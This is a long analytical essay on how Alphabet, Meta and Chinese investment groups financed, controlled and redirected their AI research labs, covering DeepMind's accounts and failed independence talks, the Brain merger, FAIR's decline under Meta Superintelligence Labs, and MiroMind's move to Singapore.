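DeepMind spent most of its money on staff. Staff costs nearly doubled to £398 million in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019), and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts them at £473 million in 2019, about two-thirds of that year's expenses. DeepMind's directors attributed the 2019 rise in expenses mainly to staff and technical infrastructure, so the accounts include at least some of the cost of computing.

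Until 2019 the group covered much of the gap with loans. At the end of 2018 DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. DeepMind could not have repaid this from its £103 million of income, and an ordinary lender would have taken over the company or closed it.

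Google Ireland Holdings, another Alphabet subsidiary, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's loans and interest in 2019. The waiver equalled about 12% of the lender's operating profit that year, which was $12.3 billion (Google Ireland Holdings, 2022). DeepMind recorded the waived amount as a capital contribution, which its accounting notes define as irrevocable and non-refundable. At the start of 2021, DeepMind had £281 million of shareholder's funds, but without the contribution its debts would have exceeded its assets by £834 million.

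The waiver covered only money that DeepMind had already spent. Alphabet's only commitment to future funding was a twelve-month assurance of support from Google LLC, which Google gave for 2017 and was still giving for 2024. Few basic research projects finish within a year, so DeepMind's researchers relied on Google to renew the assurance each time.

DeepMind made its first profit, £44 million, in 2020 because the Alphabet group paid it more. Turnover more than tripled from 2019, while expenses rose by only 9%. ITPro mentioned a suggestion that "creative accounting" lay behind the jump. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) concluded that the lab's finances now depended on Google's products and business model.

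Later accounts suggest a simpler explanation. In 2018 the directors described the company's income as technical service fees, but in the accounts for 2020 DeepMind called it research and development remuneration. The accounts for 2022 explain that DeepMind bases the margin in its service agreements on the expenses of doing the research:

turnover = expenses × (1 + margin)

The figures imply a margin of about 6% in 2020, 9% in 2021 and 7% in 2022. If DeepMind had charged a 6% margin on its 2019 expenses of £717 million, the same research would have produced turnover of £760 million and an operating profit of £43 million instead of a large loss. Under this formula, DeepMind cannot make an operating loss while Alphabet keeps paying, and it reports a larger profit when it spends more.

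Groups commonly pay research subsidiaries this way, partly because tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would. TechTalks was right that DeepMind had become more dependent on Alphabet. But because the fee depends on the lab's costs and not on whether any product succeeds, the profit does not show that DeepMind's research had started to pay for itself, nor do the earlier losses show that it was worthless to Google. From 2023 DeepMind also returned some money to its parent, with its directors reporting a dividend of £175 million for that year, in effect a payment from the group to itself.

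The change in payment came soon after other changes inside the group. In November 2018 DeepMind Technologies announced that it would transfer intellectual property connected with Streams, an app for hospital clinicians, to a Google group company. Its 2019 accounts record a transfer of intellectual property to another group company on 31 October, which may have been the Streams transfer or something wider. Companies House's *Persons with significant control* lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the company's registered controller from 4 November 2019, in place of Alphabet itself. By 2020 DeepMind looked much more like a contractor, doing research for a fee and passing the results to its customer, than it had in 2014, when an agreement was supposed to protect its intellectual property from Google.

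Alphabet did not cut DeepMind's budget during these years, and the lab's share of the group's research spending held steady before rising. Alphabet's total spending on research and development rose from $21.4 billion in 2018 to $31.6 billion in 2021, according to its annual reports. At average exchange rates, DeepMind's expenses were about 3.5% of that total each year from 2018 to 2020, and about 5.5% in 2021. Share awards may explain part of the jump in 2021, because the directors attributed the next year's fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including share-based pay. Alphabet may also have recorded some of DeepMind's computing costs in other companies.

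### The talks on independence

The founders wanted a stronger guarantee than annual support, and Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had spent years trying to get one. techyes.pages.dev's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of an article from The Verge, summarises her report. According to the quotations in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders thought a single corporate entity should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

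*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists ways they discussed to achieve this, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. In a partial spin-out, other owners would have held some of DeepMind's shares, but Alphabet would have kept control of the lab's work as long as it held more than half of the votes.

The non-profit route could have changed much more. British non-profits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders. The members appoint the directors, and each promises a small fixed sum if the company fails. If Alphabet had been the only member, it would have kept control. The founders' reasoning implies that people outside Alphabet would have needed enough votes to overrule it, although the 2021 reports were clearer about the structure than about who would have had votes.

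In late April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the bid for independence was over. Singh reported that Alphabet had called off the negotiations. Hassabis also said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats. This gave most members a conflict of interest, since the board might have to stop Google's plans. The 2014 agreement had promised a board with sole control of AGI.

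Alphabet's reasons for refusing have to be inferred, and the most obvious is money. Alphabet supplied nearly all of DeepMind's income, and the lab's expenses reached £1,254 million in 2021. If outsiders had held the deciding votes, Alphabet would have paid for research that others could direct, or even share with its competitors. It could have attached conditions to its funding, but conditions strict enough to protect it would have taken away much of the independence the founders wanted.

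The research had also become more useful to Google. In 2014 a promise about AGI had little practical effect on the company, because few people expected AGI to be built soon. By 2018 a team called DeepMind for Google was applying the lab's research to Google's products, and machine learning had become important to most of them. If Google had given up control of the lab in 2021, it would have lost its say over methods it already used.

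The founders had less to bargain with than in 2014. Facebook was no longer bidding for DeepMind, and Alphabet owned the company, paid the staff and supplied the computers. The founders' remaining threat was to leave with some colleagues, but they would then have needed another backer willing to spend more than £1 billion a year.

OpenAI's history supports both sides of the argument over DeepMind's independence. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, but could not raise enough for the computing it wanted. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion. This suggests that a non-profit DeepMind would have struggled without Alphabet's money. But OpenAI's non-profit board kept legal control of the new arm, so a lab could take outside investment and still be controlled by a body without shareholders, at least for a time. Alphabet could have tried something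 similar, but had no need to because it already owned the lab.

### Isomorphic Labs

Six months after the talks ended, Alphabet allowed a separate company to grow out of DeepMind. It announced Isomorphic Labs on 4 November 2021 (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*). Hassabis became its chief executive while continuing to run DeepMind. The company built on AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that in 2020 had predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods. Drug designers need those shapes because most medicines work by attaching to a protein.

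Isomorphic had a separate name and purpose, which DeepMind's leaders had wanted for their own lab, but it raised none of the difficulties that their proposals did. Alphabet controlled it, and its likely customers were drug companies, which do not compete with Google. It was commercial from the start, and its success would add to the value of Other Bets. The general AI research stayed where it was, so Google kept control over the methods used in its products.

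A separate company may be better than a division at hiring chemists and signing contracts with drug companies, and this was probably a stronger motive for creating Isomorphic than any wish to protect research from Alphabet. The separation did not solve the commitment problem either, because Alphabet would control both parties to any promise it made to Isomorphic.

### How much freedom DeepMind had

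There is a strong case that Alphabet was a patient owner. DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion between 2017 and 2019 alone, and few investors would have covered losses that large at a company with no product. According to Smith, DeepMind operated largely independently until 2023 and was free to use Alphabet's money and hardware for speculative research on subjects from robotics to protein folding. It produced AlphaGo and AlphaFold in this period.

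Hassabis could also turn down opportunities that might have helped Alphabet commercially. People familiar with the events told reporters in 2025 that he declined an offer from OpenAI around 2019 to form a joint venture in advanced AI. They also said he did not prioritize a project to apply AI to financial trading, which included exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock and eventually disbanded. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Alphabet had the formal authority, but Hassabis had much of the real authority over what DeepMind worked on.

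The less generous view is that Alphabet made no commitment to DeepMind that it could not reverse. It supported the lab with loans and one-year assurances, moved intellectual property out of it, and refused the founders' request for a legal limit on Alphabet's power. Google's takeover of the Streams app and its team is the clearest case of redirection before 2021, though Streams was not basic research.

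These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about what Alphabet did and the other is about what it was free to do. Brusco and Panunzi argued that a power can weaken researchers' effort even when it isn't used. DeepMind's results in these years suggest that the effect was small there, perhaps because its budget kept growing. Its leaders' years of negotiating for independence suggest that they were worried anyway, and they knew Alphabet better than outsiders did.

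The holding-company structure explains little of this. Alphabet's separate segment gave DeepMind some distance from Google's products, but how much depended on who ran the group and how much Google needed the research. Google merged the lab with Google Brain in April 2023, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as a way to speed up progress. According to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, and his successor in that role reports directly to Pichai without the title of DeepMind chief executive.

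## Google and Meta turn their research labs toward products, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict text from large amounts of writing and can then answer questions or write computer code. Google and Meta had both employed researchers on such models for years, and Google's researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017. But OpenAI, with a few hundred employees, turned the work into a chatbot that the public wanted. Over the next three years Alphabet and Meta rebuilt their research to catch up. Meta, which is not a holding company, treated its older lab more harshly than Alphabet did.

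### What the parents now needed from research

Before ChatGPT, language models were one research subject among many, and a parent company could wait to see which would make money. Afterwards, Google had to worry about Search, because people who can ask a chatbot may not look at a page of links and ads. Meta faced a less direct threat, but it already depended on Apple's and Google's phones to reach its users and had reason to avoid depending on a competitor's models as well.

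Building these models also required a different kind of organisation. According to *Google*, 94040's newsletter article on the company's AI strategy, DeepMind had relied on teams of two or three researchers seeking major breakthroughs. A former employee recalled that a project with 50 people was unheard of until shortly before they left. Small projects can share a cluster of chips, but a frontier model needs a very large block of them for months. A company that splits its chips between two labs, each training its own large model, will probably end up with two weaker models. This increased the gain from winner-picking.

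ChatGPT also made Google's habit of publishing its research look harmful to its business. Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (2024) describes a week in May 2024 when OpenAI announced a new version of the model behind ChatGPT and Google launched AI Overviews, which writes answers to some searches. Both relied on the transformer, which Google had published. This was a clear example of what Arora, Belenzon and Sheer had found, that companies do less research when rivals use the results. Google DeepMind later limited what its researchers could publish.

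### Alphabet moves DeepMind's costs

Alphabet changed how it reported DeepMind's costs before it reorganised the lab. In its results for the last quarter of 2022, published about two months after ChatGPT's release, it announced that it would move DeepMind from Other Bets to its unallocated corporate costs, now called Alphabet-level activities. Alphabet included the merged lab in the same line from the second quarter of 2023, according to its *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023).

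Alphabet then recalculated its results for earlier years. The table shows the losses before and after the change, taken from its first-quarter results (Alphabet, 2023).

| Operating loss ($ million) | 2021, first reported | 2021, recast | 2022, first reported | 2022, recast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Bets | 5,281 | 4,051 | 6,083 | 4,636 |
| Unallocated corporate costs | 4,761 | 3,085 | 2,679 | 1,299 |

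When Alphabet moved DeepMind from Other Bets to corporate costs, the restated 2022 loss in Other Bets fell by about $1.45 billion, a little more than DeepMind's expenses that year of about $1.25 billion at average exchange rates. The restated 2021 loss fell by $1.23 billion, although DeepMind had spent about $1.7 billion. Corporate costs should have risen with the move, but they fell in both years because Alphabet also changed its rules for sharing costs and charged more of them to its businesses. These changes therefore give only a rough idea of what the lab cost.

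Outsiders can learn even less about the years since, because the same line also covers philanthropy and certain fines, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. Alphabet reported a loss of $9.2 billion on this line in 2023, and the loss grew over the next two years. The 2023 loss included about $2.5 billion of first-quarter charges for layoffs and office closures, so spending on AI probably grew faster between 2023 and 2024 than the total loss did.

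The move may also have affected who could compete with the lab for money. Pichai uses each segment's operating income to divide resources among them. Google DeepMind does not belong to a segment, so its budget does not reduce any product executive's profit. This protects the lab somewhat from the heads of Search and Cloud, but not from Pichai. The lab's purpose is also narrower than it was in Other Bets. Item 1 of Alphabet's annual report for 2025 describes the central research as including "the frontier models that serve our businesses".

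### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Pichai announced on 20 April 2023 that Google would combine DeepMind with Google Brain, then a team in Google Research. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Alphabet's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. The two labs had been rivals within Alphabet, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

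In his note to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, Pichai argued that one team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would make faster progress. Hassabis would run the merged lab and lead research to "help power the next generation of our products and services". Jeff Dean, who had headed Brain, became Google's chief scientist, a role Pichai called "elevated", and reported directly to Pichai. Dean's first big project was the series of models that Google later released as Gemini, which could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

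Hassabis told his staff that the work needed greater speed and simpler decisions. He added a vice-president of product, Eli Collins, to his leadership team. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, he also created a Scientific Board, led by DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Scientists still chose much of the research, but a board with a view of the whole programme now oversaw even teams of two or three.

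Brain stopped being a separate lab when Google merged it with DeepMind, even though Brain had worked much more closely on Google's products. Its researchers had built TensorFlow, the machine-learning software that many Google teams used, and had helped to invent the transformer. DeepMind, which had tried to win legal independence two years earlier, supplied the head of the merged lab. Closeness to the parent's business may protect research from neglect, but it did not protect Brain from reorganisation. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, pointed out at the time that many of the scientists behind the two labs' best-known work had already left.

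Before the merger, researchers who disliked one lab's priorities could in principle move to the other, and an idea that one lab turned down could find support in the other. Fulghieri and Sevilir argued that a merger between companies leaves specialists with one fewer company that might bid for them. Google's merger had the same effect on a smaller scale within one group, so Google may have gained less from its researchers' initiative. The gain from pooling chips was probably larger than this loss in 2023, when one strong model mattered more to Google than a wide range of ideas.

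### From research lab to product team

In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving all the Google Research teams that built large models into Google DeepMind, "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place". He also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams there to bring them closer to where Google trained its models. Two other Google Research groups, which worked on photography and on AI that runs on phones, joined the unit that makes Android and Pixel devices.

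Google Research kept its work on computing systems, including quantum computers, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Pichai described this as a clearer mandate. But a researcher there with an idea for a large model would now presumably have to persuade another lab. Google Research is more likely than DeepMind to have been deprioritised, since it lost staff and probably compute. But Alphabet doesn't publish Google Research's budget or its share of the chips, so the transfers are the only evidence.

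In October 2024 the team that ran the Gemini app, Google's answer to ChatGPT, also joined the lab. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to improve feedback between the app and the models and to make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage at which developers adjust a trained model to follow instructions and behave as users want. His reasoning is sensible, because user complaints help the people who can fix the model. But the move also made the head of a lab founded to pursue AGI responsible for a consumer app with a large, direct competitor.

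Some staff disliked the change. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, Bloomberg interviewed about two dozen Google employees for its June 2024 report, and the merger had frustrated employees. One DeepMind researcher told Smith they had wondered what would happen to fundamental research programmes when managers asked for more commercial impact. Smith also counted 16 new ventures by former DeepMind staff in twelve months, up from seven the year before. But investors were eager to fund almost any AI start-up in those years, so the increase may be due as much to easy funding as to unhappiness at the lab.

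The lab later lost some of its most experienced people. David Silver, who led its work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised $1.1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo with him, had left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI.

Hassabis told an interviewer that, given the choice, he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and done more projects like AlphaFold (extracts are in Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*). The remark suggests that DeepMind's direction after 2022 came from outside the lab, though he did not blame Alphabet and had supported the merger in public. An independent DeepMind would also have had to respond to ChatGPT or explain to its investors why it would not.

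In exchange, DeepMind got Brain's engineers, a product with a large audience and a stronger claim on Google's chips. Alphabet redirected the lab but gave it more money, so neither its budget nor its staff was cut. Someone reading only the subsidiary's accounts could have missed the redirection, which was the largest change in the lab's history.

### FAIR and the first Llama models

Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 as the founding director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), according to Thubron's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave company*. LeCun had pioneered the neural networks that computers use to recognise images. FAIR opened a month before Google bought DeepMind and was a division of Facebook from the start. Its researchers published most of their work and gave away much of their software. LeCun later became Meta's chief AI scientist and oversaw long-term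 research.

FAIR's place in the company changed several times. In 2022 Meta put the lab into Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. In February 2023 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a separate product group for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and FAIR stayed outside it. In January 2024 he brought the two closer together again. He could make these changes by announcement, without any legal steps, whereas Alphabet's move of DeepMind between segments appeared in its accounts.

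FAIR's researchers built the first Llama, a language model that Meta released in February 2023, and then the product group took over. LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM work after that, according to *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder's summary of his Financial Times interview. He complained that the product teams should have used his researchers' many new ideas but chose what was safe and proven. If he is right, Meta, somewhat like Xerox with PARC, failed to make use of its own lab's ideas.

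The product teams had reason to be careful about new methods, because they had deadlines and a method that fails after months of training wastes an enormous amount of compute. The researchers and the product teams were probably both acting sensibly given their jobs, and only someone above both groups could have made the product teams take more risk. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had that power as both controlling shareholder and chief executive, and he used it in 2025.

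### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it fell behind models from American, Chinese and French competitors. Its reputation suffered further over its results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. According to The Decoder, the use of different versions became known almost as soon as Meta released the model, so LeCun is not the only source for it.

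In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta seems to have wanted Wang at least as much as the shares. Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and personally recruited more than 50 researchers from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta και Ζούκερμπεργκ παρουσιάζουν το Muse Spark*. Some offers were reportedly worth up to $100 million.

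Meta then froze hiring, citing budget planning, and divided the organisation into four units for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. FAIR became the research unit. Wang ran TBD Lab, the small unit that develops Meta's most capable models. Zuckerberg said breakthroughs come more readily from small, nimble teams who can see the whole project than from large, complicated organisations. He chose the one problem TBD Lab worked on, whereas DeepMind's small research teams had once each chosen their own.

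FAIR was by then one of four units under Wang, a 28-year-old executive who had never run a research lab. LeCun, who was 65 and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, reported to him. LeCun thought Wang learned quickly but was inexperienced and did not know how researchers work or what attracts or repels them. He also objected to the arrangement itself, saying, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

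### The October 2025 cuts and LeCun's departure

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups. According to Thubron, the cuts fell mostly on FAIR and the teams for AI products and infrastructure, while TBD Lab lost nobody. Meta said it wanted to streamline its work and remove layers from its decision-making.

Explaining his departure, LeCun said that after Llama 4, Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. He also believed that the new recruits were convinced LLMs would lead to superintelligence, whereas he calls LLMs a "dead end" on that road. He said that some people at Meta wanted him to stop saying so in public, and that staying became "politically difficult". Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported that he had clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction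 of research.

Meta's reason fits a company that had built up overlapping teams through years of reorganisation, but it does not explain why the cuts spared the one unit that had just hired at the highest pay. LeCun's story about lost confidence explains what happened to the product group but not the cuts at FAIR, since by his own account he had little to do with Llama after the first version. He was also about to raise money for a company based on the idea that LLMs are a dead end, which gave him a reason to describe his departure as a scientific dispute.

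A simpler explanation is that Zuckerberg thought better LLMs were the most valuable use of additional money, a judgement LeCun thinks is wrong. HuffPost Greece puts Meta's investment in AI at $72 billion in 2025 and up to $135 billion in 2026. FAIR lost staff while this spending was rising, so its share of Meta's AI effort must have shrunk. This makes it one of the clearest examples of deprioritisation at a large AI company.

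LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he left at the end of the year after 12 years there. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), develops world models, which learn from video and spatial data as well as text so that they can predict how the physical world behaves and plan what to do in it. The approach builds on V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta. He became executive chairman and left the job of chief executive to Alex LeBrun, saying he was too disorganised and too old for it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still arguing against LLMs in July 2026, when he explained his departure at a conference.

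AMI raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors that included Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Nvidia, according to StartupCafe's *A plecat de la Meta (Facebook)*. LeCun resembled the restless manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model, and AMI was his outside option. To keep him, Meta would probably have had to fund world models on a similar scale and let him run the work, but it apparently preferred to spend the money on people who agreed with its plan.

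### Meta without a holding company

FAIR was no safer from redirection than DeepMind, although Meta is not a holding company, which suggests that the holding-company form did not cause parents to redirect research. Google and Meta both put more money into large language models, and each put one executive in charge of the work and asked its researchers to help with products. Meta also cut jobs and lost its best-known scientist.

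DeepMind's legal form might have protected it, since a separate company with its own directors and a London headquarters is harder to dissolve than an internal team. But the protection cannot have been strong, because Alphabet ended DeepMind's separate place in the group with one announcement and did not need to change the subsidiary to do it. Hassabis probably owed his position more to his record. His lab had produced AlphaFold and had its own language models, so Pichai could choose a leader from inside, whereas Zuckerberg had to choose one just after Meta's latest model had disappointed him.

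Pressure from competitors led Google and Meta to reorganise their AI research, and the performance of each company's own models seems to have decided who ended up in charge. The timing supports this explanation. Google reorganised within five months of ChatGPT's release, when Search seemed to be in danger. Meta created a product group at almost the same time but left FAIR's leaders in place for two more years, until Llama 4 failed. Two companies are too few to settle the question, particularly as founders held most of the votes at both, but they do show that a parent does not need a holding company to demote a research lab.

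### What each parent got

Google's merged lab eventually produced a leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, which went to the top of LMArena's text rankings after its release in November 2025. LMArena users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, Alphabet claimed the lead in text, vision and turning images into video. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro had spread faster than any of its earlier models and that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. Alphabet had cut the cost of running Gemini by 78% over the year. Such savings matter a lot to a company with that many users, and researchers who work far from the product would be less likely to look for them.

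Pichai has credited the merger of Brain and DeepMind with speeding up Gemini. It may have helped, but Alphabet also bought far more chips during these years, and there is no way to know what the two labs would have achieved separately with the same chips. Google's lead did not last. Gemini's delays in 2026 left the company catching up for the second time in four years, according to Fortune. The app still passed 950 million monthly users that summer, Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

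Meta's results came faster but were more modest. In January 2026 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the new lab's first models, produced after about six months, were "very good" but still needed a great deal of work (Outlook Business' *Project Avocado & Mango*). Meta released the first of them, Muse Spark, in April. The company had rebuilt its AI software and infrastructure "from the ground up" in nine months, according to Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026). Meta's shares rose 8% after the announcement. Meta admitted that the model had gaps in coding (Business Novinite's *Meta разработи първия си AI модел за 14 млрд. долара*), and in July it claimed major gains there (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*).

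Meta gave up some of the openness that had distinguished its labs. Llama had been free to download, and FAIR had published openly for most of its history. Muse Spark was not an open model, although Meta said that some later versions would be. Dawn Song, whom Meta appointed vice-president of AI research in June 2026, described the next frontier as AI agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Agents carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. Meta also kept reorganising, and in March 2026 it created another engineering group, outside Superintelligence Labs, to supply data and tests for its models, with up to 50 employees for each manager (The Decoder, *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*).

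Meta may still benefit from the research it stopped backing. When LeCun left, the company said it planned to partner with his start-up, AMI. This would fit the pattern Seru saw after mergers, when companies used alliances to move uncertain research outside the company. Investors would carry most of the cost of world models, LeCun would choose the research, and Meta could still buy or license the results if they worked. But Meta would be one of several customers, and AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

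## Investment groups and conglomerates that start their own labs, 2023–2026

While Alphabet and Meta reorganised labs they already had, several entrepreneurs in China used money from other businesses to start new ones after ChatGPT's release. Chen Tianqiao, who made his fortune in online games, created MiroMind inside his investment group, Shanda. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Kai-Fu Lee started 01.AI with backing from Sinovation Ventures, the venture capital firm he chairs. The online retailer Alibaba, which built the Qwen models, planned for part of 2023 to run itself as a holding company.

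Chen and Liang had no public shareholders to satisfy, which seems to suit long-term research, and they paid for work that a listed company might have refused. But in 2026 Chen split his lab's work between countries, and Liang took outside money for the first time. Doubts about the quality of the research seem to have played little part in either decision.

### Shanda and its companies

Shanda raised $152 million on Nasdaq in 2004, and Chen became a billionaire at 30. After Tencent and Alibaba overtook the company, he took it private in 2012 and turned it into an investment group, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up*. After that, he did not have to explain a research budget to public shareholders.

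Shanda Group lists six incubated companies on its website: Tanka, NewsBang, GrandMirror, Theta, MiroMind and EverMind. It also invests in public companies, start-ups, property and natural resources. These investments compete with the labs for money, but a property portfolio doesn't need AI researchers or large clusters of chips. Chen therefore faced an easier problem than Pichai, who has to divide the same chips among Google's products, cloud customers and researchers.

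Chen also pays for research through the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, which he and his wife founded in 2016 for brain research. A philanthropic institute can support work with no prospect of profit, so he can choose whether to pursue an idea there or in his business. Caixin's *Gaming Tycoon Chen Tianqiao on His $1 Billion Bet* (2025) summarises his view that today's models only rearrange what people already know and stop thinking when nobody prompts them. He wants AI that stays active, remembers, and makes discoveries. The institute has launched a laboratory for spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of brain cells more closely than the networks behind ChatGPT do.

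Chen could pay for his alternative to LLMs himself, whereas LeCun, who also doubted that LLMs were enough, had to leave Meta and find investors before he could build a company around his. In November 2025 Chen pledged $1 billion worth of computing power to AI research around the world, and The Straits Times put Shanda's total commitment to what he calls "discoverable AI" at $2 billion. Of this, $100 million had gone into MiroMind by April 2026. That is a generous budget for 60 scientists, but SpaceX's capital spending on AI in the first quarter of 2026 averaged almost as much per day. MiroMind could not have afforded to compete with Google or OpenAI at training the largest models.

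### Half the profits

In a speech for Shanda's 25th anniversary in December 2024, Chen promised to give the teams half of the profits from every AI project the group incubated and to put the other half back into research and development. He named three problems he wanted the projects to solve: making business decisions, distributing content without trapping readers in echo chambers, and helping old people stay healthy and young people grow up happy. He said he would also continue to fund basic research, including work on long-term memory for AI. Sun (2024) published a translation of the speech in *The Success of Young AI Talents Defines My Success Again*.

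Taken literally, the promise leaves nothing for the owner to take out of the projects. Chen could make such a promise only because he had no outside investors, who usually want a return within some period.

A profit share, though, pays researchers nothing until there is a profit. OpenAI employees have been able to sell shares while the company was losing billions of dollars, because investors expected it to make money later. Chen can also stop a project before it makes a profit, so profit sharing raises the reward for success without solving the commitment problem.

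A group can also easily move profits between its companies. Suppose one Shanda company earns 100 from an application built on a model that another Shanda company trained, and pays the model's developers a licence fee of 30. If neither company has other income or costs, the developers share 15 and the application team shares 35. If the fee is zero, the application team shares 50 and the developers get nothing. Chen controls both companies, so he would set the fee, just as Alphabet decides what DeepMind earns. The example became relevant to MiroMind thirteen months after the speech, when Shanda put research and applications into different subsidiaries.

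### MiroMind's research

Chen started MiroMind in 2025 with Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who had worked at the AI company SenseTime. According to Zhang (2025), they hoped to build the next OpenAI. Their early work was on deep research, in which an AI system searches for information over many steps, checks it and writes up an answer. The Chen Institute reported in August 2025 that MiroMind's system had scored 82.4 on GAIA, a test whose questions take several steps and tools to answer. The company released the models, data and training methods, and Dai emphasised that others could reproduce the whole project.

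By September MiroMind also topped FutureX, a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast events. Chen wanted to build the world's best predictive model, and forecasting is close to his older aim of using AI for business decisions. In early 2026 the company released MiroThinker 1.5, its main model for search.

This was a small, open research programme on a subject its owner cared about. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, thinks China has too few such programmes. At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, he blamed the economy, the business environment and the culture for a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. He argued that Chinese researchers do well once someone has shown that a method works, but that few want to explore a problem such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether success is possible. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation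 of 2026* has a translation. Chen had been funding research on long-term memory, among other subjects, for over a year, so his group is at least some evidence that a wealthy owner can fill the gap.

### The move to Singapore

Eight days after that conference, Shanda announced a reorganisation. MiroMind, as a standalone company in Singapore, would work only on frontier AGI research, while other Shanda subsidiaries would use AI in products for their local markets. MiroMind's *Strategic Realignment and Compliance Standards* (2026) attributed the change to the rules of the countries where the group operated, without naming a country or a rule. It also announced the immediate end of Dai's role as "Technical Advisor".

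MiroMind asked some of its Shanghai researchers to move to Singapore and told them that this would ensure that their AGI research continued, according to tech360.tv's *Shanda Group's MiroMind Shifts AI Research to Singapore*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. This implied that anyone who stayed would have to give up that research, or at least do it for someone else. Shanda had not announced a cut in the research budget, but the effect could be much the same for a researcher in Shanghai.

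Shanda had to worry about both the American and Chinese governments. American politicians were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through foreign cloud services, and a research company based wholly in Singapore might find it easier to buy computing power than one with a laboratory in Shanghai. Meanwhile, China's commerce ministry was checking whether the sale of Manus, an AI start-up, to Meta had broken Chinese rules on exporting technology. Manus's founders had developed their technology in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025, a few months before Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for it.

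So the move that might reassure American officials was very likely to alarm Chinese ones. According to a headline on the news site Ben's Bites, the Washington Post reported that Chinese authorities had ordered MiroMind not to send talent and research out of the country. Chen gave Bloomberg a milder account in April. He said officials contacted his team in March and cautioned it against transferring technology abroad unilaterally, and that he resolved the matter by describing the barriers he planned to put up inside the company.

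### Why Dai left

Dai told the Washington Post that he left because MiroMind had tried to force him to relocate overseas. Chen denied it.

MiroMind gave its version in an internal notice that reached reporters on 24 April. According to the notice, Dai proposed to resign on 15 January, three days before the public announcement. He offered MiroMind 15% of a new company in return for the right to use MiroMind's intellectual property and take the core members of its team in China. MiroMind accused him of breaching business integrity. GMT8 Press' *Dispute over equity consideration* (2026), which reported the notice, added that Dai had not responded publicly.

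Both accounts may be partly true. A professor with a job in Beijing who did not want to move abroad would have had good reason to propose a separate company in China, and MiroMind's description of the terms doesn't rule out that someone had pressed him to relocate. The request to staff in Shanghai supports his account of the circumstances but doesn't establish that anyone tried to force him. The company wrote the notice during a quarrel with a former partner, so the 15% offer needs independent confirmation.

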